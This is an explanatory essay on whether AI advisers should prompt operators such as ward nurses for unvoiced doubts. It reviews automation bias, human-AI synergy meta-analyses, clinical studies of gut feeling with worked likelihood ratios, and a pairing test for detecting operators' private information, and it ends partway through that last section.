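# Designing AI advisers that draw out and weigh their operators' unspoken doubts

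## What an unspoken doubt is and why an AI adviser might ask for it

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends an action or estimates a risk and leaves the decision to a person. That person, the operator, may be a nurse, a pilot, an intelligence analyst or anyone else who can accept, change or reject the output. Usually, information goes only from the system to the operator, who receives a score or a recommendation and confirms it. An unspoken doubt is an operator's unstated sense, perhaps not yet put into words, that the recommendation or the situation around it is wrong. A designer could have the system ask for that doubt before anyone acts. Whether asking improves decisions is an open question, and the answer may well differ between workplaces.

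A monitoring system on a surgical ward might give a low risk score to a man two days out from bowel surgery, based on his pulse, blood pressure, temperature and recent blood results, and schedule his next observations in four hours. His nurse is uneasy. The numbers are fine, but he was chatty on the evening round and now answers in single words, and she doesn't like his colour. He may just be tired. She has eleven other patients, the score is green, and the screen has no field for "he doesn't look right". Nobody asks her what she thinks, and she confirms the schedule. If he deteriorates at three in the morning, the log will contain her confirmation of the low-risk rating and no record of her unease.

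Her unease could come from a fact she would state if someone asked. Perhaps his wife mentioned at visiting time that he has stopped the steroid tablets he took for years, and nobody has entered this in the chart. It could also come from a pattern she recognises but cannot name, because she has watched many patients after this operation and has some feel for the hours before one deteriorates. Researchers have studied how reliable this kind of worry is in nurses. Or her unease could have nothing to do with this man. She is nine hours into a shift, she lost a patient in the same bay last week, and she would feel the same about any patient in that bed.

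A fact is easy to follow up, since someone can ring the wife. It is much harder to tell a pattern the nurse can't name from stray unease, because the two may feel alike to the nurse and will often produce the same answer, something like "I'm just not happy with him".

### Private information and the broken leg

Private information is anything with predictive value that the operator has and the model does not use. The steroid tablets count, and so does the unnamed pattern if it does predict trouble, but the stray unease does not. Even a remark recorded in the free-text notes is private information if the model uses only vital signs and blood results.

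*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted advising at colleges, introduces its theory with an example based on a real case. A student told an adviser about a medical condition that ruled out walking long distances, which the algorithm's data did not include. The adviser built a timetable around nearby classrooms, and the student got good grades. A clinician described a similar gap in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of clinicians using an AI system for sepsis. The clinician thought that hepatorenal syndrome, a kidney failure brought on by liver disease, was making a patient's case worse, and wished the AI could take that risk into account. The clinician did not think the data yet existed for AI to make treatment decisions in patients with both conditions.

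The standard argument about such gaps comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who maintained in the 1950s that simple statistical formulas usually predict at least as well as experts do. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare in its data to matter, and any sensible person would drop the prediction for tonight. In a broken-leg case, a fact missing from the model makes its normally good prediction wrong.

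A broken leg is easy to verify and almost always keeps people at home. Most of the reasons experts give for setting a formula aside have neither property, and Meehl did not mean his example to justify acting on hunches. An expert who claims such an exception in every third case will probably do worse than the formula. The stopped steroids come fairly close to Meehl's standard, but the patient's colour is much further from it.

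A doubt can also repeat information the model already uses. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the person's information and the AI's as summaries drawn from a common pool of cues. The more the two overlap, the less one can add to the other. The framework concerns what an AI adds to a person's judgment, but the same reasoning applies to what a person adds to an AI's. If the nurse is worried because the man's pulse has crept up, and the score already includes his pulse, her worry may be correct and still add nothing.

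### Why operators stay quiet

The nurse could have spoken up without being asked, but workload, rank and automation bias all discourage that. Automation bias, which human-factors researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own correct judgment. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information against it, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. If the man on the ward is getting worse, the nurse has made a commission error, because she confirmed the low-risk schedule even though his manner and colour worried her.

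A wrong suggestion from an AI can greatly reduce a radiologist's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so these figures do not carry over to a working clinic. The drop in accuracy suggests that many radiologists had the skill to rate the mammograms correctly but deferred to the suggestion.

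A well-timed question might prevent this loss. But the bias could just as easily affect the answer. An operator who defers to a green score may type "no concerns" for the same reason she would have clicked "confirm". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 article on medical education, adds that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check, and a nurse with only a feeling to go on has very little to check it against.

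### Where asking can help

For any single decision the adviser is right or wrong, and so is the judgment that the operator would have reached alone.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator right** | Nothing to gain; the question costs time | A doubt can lead to a corrective override, in which the operator rejects wrong advice |
| **Operator wrong** | A doubt can lead to a mistaken override, in which the operator rejects right advice | A doubt helps only if the operator senses the error without knowing the right answer |

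Operators over-rely on an adviser when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject right advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measure these outcomes. They warn against using trust as a measure of either, since an operator who trusts a very accurate system and accepts everything will score well without telling good advice from bad.

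Asking about doubts can improve a decision only when the adviser is wrong and the operator has some sign of it. The operator does not need to know the right answer. The nurse might suspect a chest infection when the patient actually has a bowel leak, and her doubt would still bring a doctor to the bedside.

Asking about doubts can help only when the adviser is wrong and the operator has some sign of the error but wouldn't mention it unasked. Suppose, with invented figures, that the adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100. If operators have some sign of the error in four of the other ten, and would have spoken up unasked in one of those four, asking can prevent at most three wrong decisions. If the question also leads operators to reject right advice in four of the 90 cases, the total number of wrong decisions rises. Asking might still be worthwhile on a hospital ward, where missing a patient's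 deterioration does far more harm than a needless check, but the designer would need real figures to show that.

### How people and AI have done together

If operators caught the adviser's errors and accepted its correct advice, the two together would be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call synergy. On average, experiments have not found synergy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

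The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people alone outperformed the AI (0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. The AI alone was 73% accurate on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone managed 55% and people with the AI 69%, so involving people lowered the AI's accuracy by four points. In classifying birds, people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. A plausible hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

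In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Operators were therefore already free to object, but on average this freedom did not produce synergy. Whether asking them directly for their doubts would do more is a separate question.

In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering newer systems, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found much the same pattern. They used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Asking for doubts divides the task in a small way, since the model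 makes the estimate and the operator supplies information missing from the model's inputs. The finding about divided tasks is exploratory, however, and other features of those experiments could explain it.

Experimental design may also explain part of the poor results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures and found tentative evidence of higher synergy when participants learned afterwards whether they had been right. Most of the studies gave little attention to such learning. A nurse who hears the next morning how her patient did has a chance to learn how reliable her doubts are.

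### What the model's inputs leave out

The results for cases where the AI is stronger now matter most, because current models outperform unaided professionals on many written cases. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran 150 synthetic primary-care consultations in Polish. Eight physicians named the right diagnosis first in 57.0% of cases. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, did so in 66.7% to 78.7%. The study comes from the vendor of a fifth system, which scored 82.0%. Two of the four general-purpose models scored slightly below the physicians on a looser criterion that also accepted diagnoses from the reference list of alternatives.

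A test of an older model on real patients' records gave a similar result. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. At triage, where information is scarcest, o1 identified the diagnosis exactly or very closely in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two attending physicians.

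Neither study put a patient in front of the physicians. Brodeur and colleagues stress that they tested text alone, while clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds. The designs of these comparisons therefore remove most of the private information that a nurse at the bedside would have. Without it, people seem to catch few of the diagnoses that AI misses. In the Polish study, all five AI systems missed the leading diagnosis in eight consultations, and in seven of those, every physician who took the case missed it too. Eight cases are very few, but they suggest that getting a second reading of the same text is a weak reason to interrupt anyone.

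The main reason to ask, therefore, is that the nurse may know things the model's inputs leave out. If the nurse's doubt comes from rereading the chart, the model is probably the better reader. But if it comes from the man's colour and his one-word answers, better reasoning about the chart won't give the model that information. If a hospital feeds sound and video from the ward into its model, the nurse will have less information that the model lacks.

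### How much a doubt tells

If the ward system does ask, three quantities describe how informative the nurse's answers are about patients rated low-risk. Sensitivity is the share of patients who will in fact deteriorate about whom the nurse voices a doubt. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients who will stay well about whom the nurse voices a doubt. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which gives how many times more often the nurse voices a doubt about a patient who will deteriorate than about one who will stay well.

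Imagine 1,000 patients with low-risk ratings, of whom 20 will deteriorate. Nurses voice a doubt about 12 of the 20, a sensitivity of 60%, and about 98 of the 980 who stay well, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The likelihood ratio is

60% ÷ 10% = 6.

Before the question, each patient's risk was 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. A doubt multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 49, which is a risk of about 11%. Counting patients gives the same answer, since 12 of the 110 who prompt a doubt deteriorate. The other 98 doubts are false alarms.

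A fivefold rise in risk is a good reason to take another blood pressure reading, but a poor reason to move 110 people to intensive care. The result also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If nurses had doubts about 30% of the well patients, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and a doubt would raise the risk only to about 4%. Stray unease, which is equally common about well and sick patients, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the estimate.

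### Two expectations

Some designers will expect a question to recover knowledge that operators have but the model never receives. Automation bias and workload keep operators from volunteering these facts and impressions, and asking takes only a few seconds. On this view, even a doubt with a modest likelihood ratio is worth asking about when the error would be grave and checking takes little effort.

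Others will expect these doubts to be mostly noise. As an adviser improves, it makes fewer errors for operators to notice, but operators are tired or worried about as often as before, so a growing share of the doubts they voice will concern correct advice. Asking may even create doubt, since the question "is anything wrong?" suggests that something might be.

The same system may show both effects. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, report that clinicians' input can make an AI's advice better or worse. The balance can also shift over time. Alarm fatigue, the decline in attention to prompts that are frequent and mostly needless, could lead nurses to answer "no concerns" by reflex, and a doctor reading that answer could not tell it from a considered one.

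## Check how reliable unexplained worries are: evidence from clinicians

The likelihood ratio of 6 in the ward example is invented. In studies of real clinicians, the ratio ranges from about 2 to about 40. The studies differ in how readily clinicians voiced a worry, what they had already written down, and how researchers determined who was ill, so no single figure will suit every workplace. All of them concern worry about a patient, whereas an operator who doubts an AI adviser also has to overcome automation bias.

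### Children who did not seem seriously ill

The most favourable result comes from *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012), which analysed 3,890 acutely ill children and teenagers who saw a GP or community paediatrician in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded a clinical impression (whether the history and examination pointed to a serious illness) and a gut feeling (a sense that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why). A panel that did not know these answers later established which children had spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection such as pneumonia or sepsis.

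In 3,369 children, the clinical impression was of a non-serious illness. These children are fairly similar to the surgical patient with the green score, except that the same doctor made the reassuring assessment and felt the unease. Six of the 3,369 turned out to have a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| **Gut feeling** | 2 | 44 |
| **No gut feeling** | 4 | 3,319 |

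Sensitivity was 2 out of 6, or 33.3%. The false-alarm rate was 44 out of 3,363, or 1.31%. The likelihood ratio is therefore

33.3% ÷ 1.31% = 25.5.

Overall, about one child in 560 had a serious infection. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 46 children, and two of those (4.3%) had a serious infection. The other 44 worries were false alarms, even though the gut feeling had a very high likelihood ratio. Doctors also had no such feeling about four of the six children with serious infections.

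Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that doctors respond to a gut feeling about a child with a full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician, and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They also warn that if inexperienced clinicians referred every child who prompted such a feeling, emergency departments could see many unnecessary visits.

Two children are very weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 7.9 to 82.0. If one of those two doctors had felt nothing, the ratio would have halved to about 13. The result for all 3,890 children is somewhat more reliable because doctors had a gut feeling about 13 of the 21 with serious infections. The ratio was 22.4, but the full group includes children who already looked ill.

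Doctors did not always act on the feeling. Nine of the 21 seriously ill children left the first consultation without a referral, and the doctor had recorded a gut feeling about four of those nine.

A direct question could also have identified the source of some of these feelings. Among children who did not seem seriously ill, a parent's concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones raised the odds of a gut feeling about 36-fold. An adviser could ask the clinician whether the parent has mentioned this concern. However, the features on the form explained only about a third of the variation in gut feeling, so unrecorded factors may also have contributed.

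### Worry about signs already on the form

A larger English study is much less encouraging. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children who came to general practices with a cough and a respiratory infection. After completing a form on symptoms and examination findings, the GP or nurse practitioner recorded whether their gut feeling was "something is wrong". They had this feeling about 20% of the children. Of that group, 1.8% went into hospital with a respiratory infection within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others. The likelihood ratio works out at about 1.9.

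Even this modest effect came mostly from clinicians reacting to signs they had just recorded on the form. The odds of admission were 2.47 times as high among children who prompted the feeling as among those who did not. This odds ratio fell to 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.89, when Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for other predictors of admission, including age, wheeze and recession (skin drawing in around the ribs with each breath). Clinicians had heard crackles in the chests of 53% of the children who worried them and 10% of the rest.

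These clinicians' feelings would probably add little for an adviser that already has information on wheeze and recession, just as a nurse's worry about a patient's pulse adds little to a score that already includes the pulse. The feelings might add something for an adviser that has only pulse and temperature, though asking about wheeze would be better still.

The English clinicians may have understood "gut feeling" more broadly than the Flemish doctors did. To check, Turnbull and colleagues looked separately at children whose clinician reported the feeling despite a non-serious clinical impression. The odds ratio was 1.26, with an interval from 0.38 to 4.13. About 240 children had both the feeling and a low severity score, and the study's overall admission rate would predict only two or three admissions among them. The result can't rule out a moderate effect, but it counts against one close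 to the Flemish figure, which is about 38 as an odds ratio. The two studies measured different outcomes, though.

Treatment could also have made the feeling seem less reliable than it was. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who worried them and 26% of the others. If the drugs kept some children out of hospital, correct worries would look like false alarms. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that this happened much, because there is little evidence that antibiotics prevent admission in such infections.

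A prospective study from Latvia also found that gut feelings overlapped with recorded signs. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of the 46 and about 19 of the other 116, a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Urbane and colleagues call this "not significantly predictive", which is hard to reconcile with their confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.1. A gut feeling raised the probability of serious infection from 28% to 55%. But for 21 of the 23 infected children who prompted a gut feeling, the doctor had also ticked at least one red-flag sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing, so a checklist would have picked up nearly all of them.

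Parents' concern was a strong sign of illness in Flanders but nearly useless in Riga, where its likelihood ratio was 1.4. About two-thirds of parents in the emergency department there thought their child's illness was different from earlier ones, and a sign that common cannot sharply separate ill children from well ones.

Official support for gut feeling goes somewhat further than this evidence justifies. A systematic review of the factors behind children's late admission to hospital (Carter, Roland and colleagues, 2020) called for "a mandate to attend to 'gut feeling'". Only two of its 12 studies, the Flemish and the Latvian, addressed gut feeling, and their findings conflict.

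### When a suspicion orders the test that confirms it

*Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) pooled four European studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times higher when the GP had recorded a gut feeling (interval 2.26 to 7.94). An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the likelihood ratio from the same data, so using 4.24 to update a risk estimate would overstate the risk. In the Norwegian study, 58 of the 1,515 patients who aroused suspicion had cancer, compared with 24 of the 3,854 others, which gives an odds ratio of 6.35 but a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6.

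The four studies' results varied widely, with an I² (the estimated share of variation between studies that goes beyond chance) of 87%. When Friedemann Smith and colleagues left out one Danish study, I² fell to zero and the pooled odds ratio rose to 5.43. Excluding a study after seeing its result is usually a poor way to get agreement, but there is a reasonable explanation for why this one differed. Its patients were all on an urgent cancer pathway, so their GPs had already been worried enough to refer them. Cancer was found in 24% of those with a recorded gut feeling and in 14% of the rest, but because GPs were already worried about both groups, this comparison will understate how well worry predicts cancer.

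A more serious problem with all such studies is that doctors are more likely to find cancer in patients they investigate. In the Norwegian study, GPs investigated 89.5% of the patients they suspected of having cancer and 30.6% of the others. Some of the patients they did not suspect may have had undiagnosed cancer, and the study would count them as healthy.

The same thing may have happened in Spain, where 155 GPs completed a questionnaire about 1,487 adults with a new complaint (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022, *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*). The GPs felt a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations and reassurance in 75%. Within two months, 4.6% of the patients whom the researchers could follow had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. The GPs had felt alarm about 59% of these patients and 21% of the others, which gives a likelihood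 ratio of 2.8. Of the patients who caused alarm, 12% had a serious diagnosis. The odds ratio was still 5.3 after adjustment for age, sex, the type and length of the visit, and cancer-related symptoms. The alarm therefore seems to have carried information beyond those few items, though a fuller record might have explained more of it.

But the Spanish GPs also ordered more tests after feeling alarm. Over six months, 62% of the patients who caused alarm had laboratory tests and 52% had an outpatient referral, compared with 41% and 32% of those who left the GP reassured. By six months, the sensitivity of alarm had fallen from 59% to 49%. This could have happened because serious disease was found more slowly in patients nobody was worried about, or because new illnesses began after the consultation. The data can't separate the two explanations.

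### Nurses' worry on the ward

Many hospitals already let nurses call for help because they are worried about a patient, even when the vital signs look normal. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) points out that the meaning of "worry" is not always clear. A Dutch score described in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* breaks it into nine indicators, including breathing and agitation. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota tried rating worry with a single number.

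Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign*, asked nurses on two medical and two surgical units to score every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and to update the score if it changed. A 0 or 1 meant that the patient was not actively deteriorating, and 2 to 4 expressed rising worry. The nurses completed 93% of the expected forms, covering 31,159 patient-shifts. For transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours, a score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8, and a score of 4 had a ratio of 40.4. (The paper's discussion attaches the higher figure to scores of 3 and above, but its results give it for 4 alone.)

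Transfers were so rare that, even with these ratios, most patients who worried clinicians were not transferred. The risk of transfer was 0.15% per patient-day at baseline, 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a 4.

Yet the nurses were usually right when judged by whether the patient had deteriorated at all. Reviewers who did not know the scores examined 492 episodes in which a nurse had scored 3 or 4, or had scored 2 and asked a clinician to come. They confirmed a true deterioration in 380 of them, or 77%. Most patients who deteriorate recover on the ward, perhaps after fluids or oxygen, so a study that counts only intensive-care transfers records the nurse's worry about them as a false alarm. The reviewers looked only at episodes the nurses had picked out, so they could not measure how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

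Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that the nurses' score outperformed most published early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs. But they did not calculate an early warning score for the same patients. They also could not tell how much of the nurses' accuracy came from reading the vital signs, which any adviser would already have.

*Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared clinicians' judgment directly with five early warning scores, though the judgment was of a more structured kind: the urgency category that triage nurses in Rome assigned on arrival. It covered 361,927 emergency visits and measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that a patient who goes on to die or need intensive care gets a higher rating than one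 who does not. For death or intensive care admission within 24 hours, the nurses reached 0.872 and the best score reached 0.875, a difference that was not statistically significant.

When Bonadia and colleagues separated the two outcomes, the nurses beat every score at predicting admission to intensive care but did worse than all but one at predicting death. A nurse who marks a patient as an emergency makes an intensive-care bed more likely, so she may partly cause the admission she is predicting. Bonadia and colleagues also offer a more favourable explanation, that nurses pick out the patients whom rapid treatment can help, who are not always the patients most likely to die. Both explanations may be true. The nurses in the Mayo study may also have influenced the outcome they were predicting, since they called a doctor or other clinician in 97% of cases when their score rose to 3.

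### What separates the results

| Study | Outcome | Risk before | Share of cases with worry | Risk after worry | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, non-serious impression | Serious infection | 0.2% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 25.5 |
| Turnbull and colleagues | Hospital admission, 30 days | 0.9% | 20% | 1.8% | 1.9 |
| Urbane and colleagues | Serious bacterial infection | 28% | 26% | 55% | 3.1 |
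| Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues | Serious disease, 2 months | 4.6% | 22% | 12% | 2.8 |
| Romero-Brufau and colleagues, score 3 or 4 | Intensive care, 24 hours | 0.15% | under 2% | 2.6% | 17.8 |

The clinicians who rarely voiced a worry had the high ratios, partly for arithmetic reasons. If clinicians worry about 20% of patients and hardly any patients are ill, the false-alarm rate must be close to 20%, so even perfect sensitivity would give a likelihood ratio of only 5. The English clinicians therefore could not have matched the Flemish ratio, however good their intuition was. They might have come closer by saying "yes" only when their feelings were strongest, but they would have missed more of the ill children.

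The other contrast in the table comes from differences in base rates. Doctors in Riga were right more than half the time with a ratio of only 3.1, because over a quarter of the children were seriously ill. An adviser that asks only about low-risk patients will face a low base rate, as the Mayo nurses did.

Gut feelings can also become less reliable in a different setting. *The necessary shift from diagnostic to prognostic research* (Dinant, Buntinx and Butler, 2007) describes a study of 320 patients with chest pain in which GPs' gut feelings predicted serious heart or lung disease in 82% of cases. When researchers repeated the study in a university hospital's emergency department, gut feelings were much worse at distinguishing ill patients from well ones. Dinant and colleagues could not say whether this was because every patient there had immediate tests and serious disease was far more common,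 or because inexperienced residents saw the patients first.

In some of these studies, the worries of more experienced clinicians were more reliable. Reviewers at the Mayo Clinic confirmed 79% of the deteriorations reported by nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% of those reported by newer nurses. In a Dutch study that Friedemann Smith and colleagues cite, when GPs with over 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, 43% of those patients had cancer, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs. In Riga, the likelihood ratio for a gut feeling was 4.9 for certified paediatricians and 2.4 for residents, although the intervals overlap widely. The residents in this sample worried too often. They had a gut feeling about 26% of the children without a serious infection, compared with 8% for the paediatricians, though they also had one about more of the children with a serious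 infection (61% compared with 39%).

Among the Flemish doctors, by contrast, those with more years in practice had fewer gut feelings that went against their clinical impression, and those feelings were no more accurate than less experienced doctors' were. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to include the triggers for these feelings in their ordinary assessment. If so, an experienced operator might give their unease as a stated reason and leave a box for unexplained doubts empty.

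### Which other occupations can expect similar results

Years in a job do not guarantee good intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when experience produces it. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition served them well, but they agreed on most points. In their account, skilled intuition is recognition: something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, whether or not the person can name it. It depends on an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice and good feedback.

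A clear example comes from neonatal intensive care, where nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive. At first the nurses could not say how. Researchers questioned them in detail about specific incidents and identified the cues they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

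Clinicians can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. The GP whose suspicion leads to a scan and the triage nurse whose rating leads to an intensive-care bed face a much milder version of this problem, because they hear about the cases they acted on but may never hear about the others.

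By these conditions, the surgical nurse is fairly well placed to sense deterioration over the next few hours, because patients deteriorate in recurring ways and she often sees the result before her shift ends. Bonadia and colleagues make a similar case for triage. A GP's hunch about cancer has a weaker basis, because the GP may not learn the answer for months. Serious infection in a child who seems well is rare, at one case in about 560, so a doctor gets very little practice at sensing it. This may be why experience did not make the Flemish doctors' feelings more accurate.

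Outside medicine, Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau. He found expertise among test pilots, livestock judges, photo interpreters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions.

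A designer should therefore apply the two conditions to the particular doubt, not to the person's job, which includes too many different tasks. An airline pilot's feeling that an approach is going wrong rests on many earlier landings, whose results the pilot saw within minutes. The same pilot's feeling about a rare electrical fault has no such experience behind it, unless the pilot has practiced for it in a simulator. An intelligence analyst who thinks that a vehicle in a photograph looks wrong may be using skill gained through training. The same analyst's feeling that a foreign government will fall within five years deserves very little weight. Kahneman and Klein cite the political scientist Philip Tetlock's long study of such forecasts, in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

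Operators cannot tell how reliable a worry is from how it feels. Kahneman and Klein maintain that skilled intuitions feel no different from unskilled ones, and that high confidence is a poor sign of accuracy. The Mayo scores qualify this slightly, since a score of 4 predicted transfer to intensive care better than scores of 3 and 4 combined. The strength of a worry may therefore be worth recording when operators have had regular cues and prompt feedback, but a stock trader's strong conviction would still be almost no evidence of accuracy.

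## Test whether your own operators know something the model does not

The Mayo Clinic researchers could not tell how much of their nurses' accuracy came from vital signs, but a hospital that records its own nurses' judgments can find out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical test that requires the features available to the model, the operator's judgment, and the outcome for each past case.

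An operator can be less accurate than a model and still know something it lacks, so comparing their accuracy would not show whether the operator has extra information. Alur and colleagues simulate an expert who sees two relevant facts but notes only whether each is high or low. A model that makes perfect use of just one of the facts has half the expert's mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome). The test still detected the expert's extra information in 94% of the simulated datasets.

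### How the test works

The null hypothesis, which the data may then contradict, is that among cases with the same recorded features, the operator's judgment has no relation to the outcome. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, where Y is the outcome, Ŷ the operator's judgment and X the recorded features. The analyst then takes these steps:

1. Pair up cases with identical or nearly identical recorded features.
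2. Count the operators' errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two judgments while leaving the outcomes in place.
4. Count the errors again, and repeat the tosses and the count about a thousand times.
5. Work out what share of these shuffled datasets have as few errors as the real one, or fewer. This share is the p-value.

If the null hypothesis is true, a nurse who worried about one of two patients with identical charts could just as easily have worried about the other, so the real records should contain about as many errors as the shuffled ones. If she was responding to something outside the chart, most swaps will add errors. Analysts usually treat a p-value below 5% as evidence against the null hypothesis.

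Suppose a surgical ward has 20 such pairs of patients. For each patient, the nurse either voiced a doubt or did not, and the patient either deteriorated or stayed well. An error is a doubt about a patient who stayed well, or no doubt about one who deteriorated.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Both patients had the same outcome, or the nurse gave the same answer about both | 12 | None |
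| The nurse doubted only the patient who deteriorated | 7 | Two more errors |
| The nurse doubted only the patient who stayed well | 1 | Two fewer errors |

The 12 pairs in the first row contribute the same number of errors however the coins land, so we can ignore them. Coins for the other eight can land in 2⁸ = 256 ways. In one of these, all eight doubts end up with the patient who deteriorated, and in eight of them, seven do. The nurses got seven right, so the share of shuffled datasets that do at least as well is

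(1 + 8) ÷ 256 = 3.5%.

The ward could reasonably conclude that its nurses knew something that wasn't in the recorded features. (Alur and colleagues break ties at random, which would lower the p-value to about 2%.) If the nurses had been right in only six of the eight pairs, the p-value would have been 14%, and the ward could have concluded very little.

### Emergency physicians and a standard risk score

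Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine features, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. The operator's judgment was the emergency physician's decision to admit the patient or send them home. Admission counted as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

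By ordinary measures, the score did at least as well as the physicians. They admitted 99% of the patients who needed admission, but also so many others that only 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have included 98% of the patients who needed admission and been right 60% of the time.

Yet the physicians did know something the score left out. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine features. In 44 of these pairs, exactly one patient needed admission and the physicians admitted exactly one. They chose the right patient in 42 of the 44 (p < 0.001). The test does not identify what they knew, but it may have been whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score omits and a physician can ask about.

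The way the researchers measured outcomes may have exaggerated this result. They counted an admission as correct if the patient received urgent treatment in hospital, but counted a discharge as wrong only if the patient died or came back to the same hospital system within 30 days. A patient who bled again and went elsewhere would have counted as a correct discharge. Alur and colleagues think the problem is limited, partly because a gastroenterologist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed treatment.

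In other settings, the test can't be used without further assumptions because some outcomes are missing. A college, for example, never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

### Finding enough pairs, and close enough ones

If the patients in a pair differ on a recorded feature such as pulse, an operator's reaction to that feature can look like private information in the test. In one simulation by Alur and colleagues, the expert had no private information, and the test should have given a false positive about 5% of the time. When they forced all 500 cases into pairs, it gave one every time.

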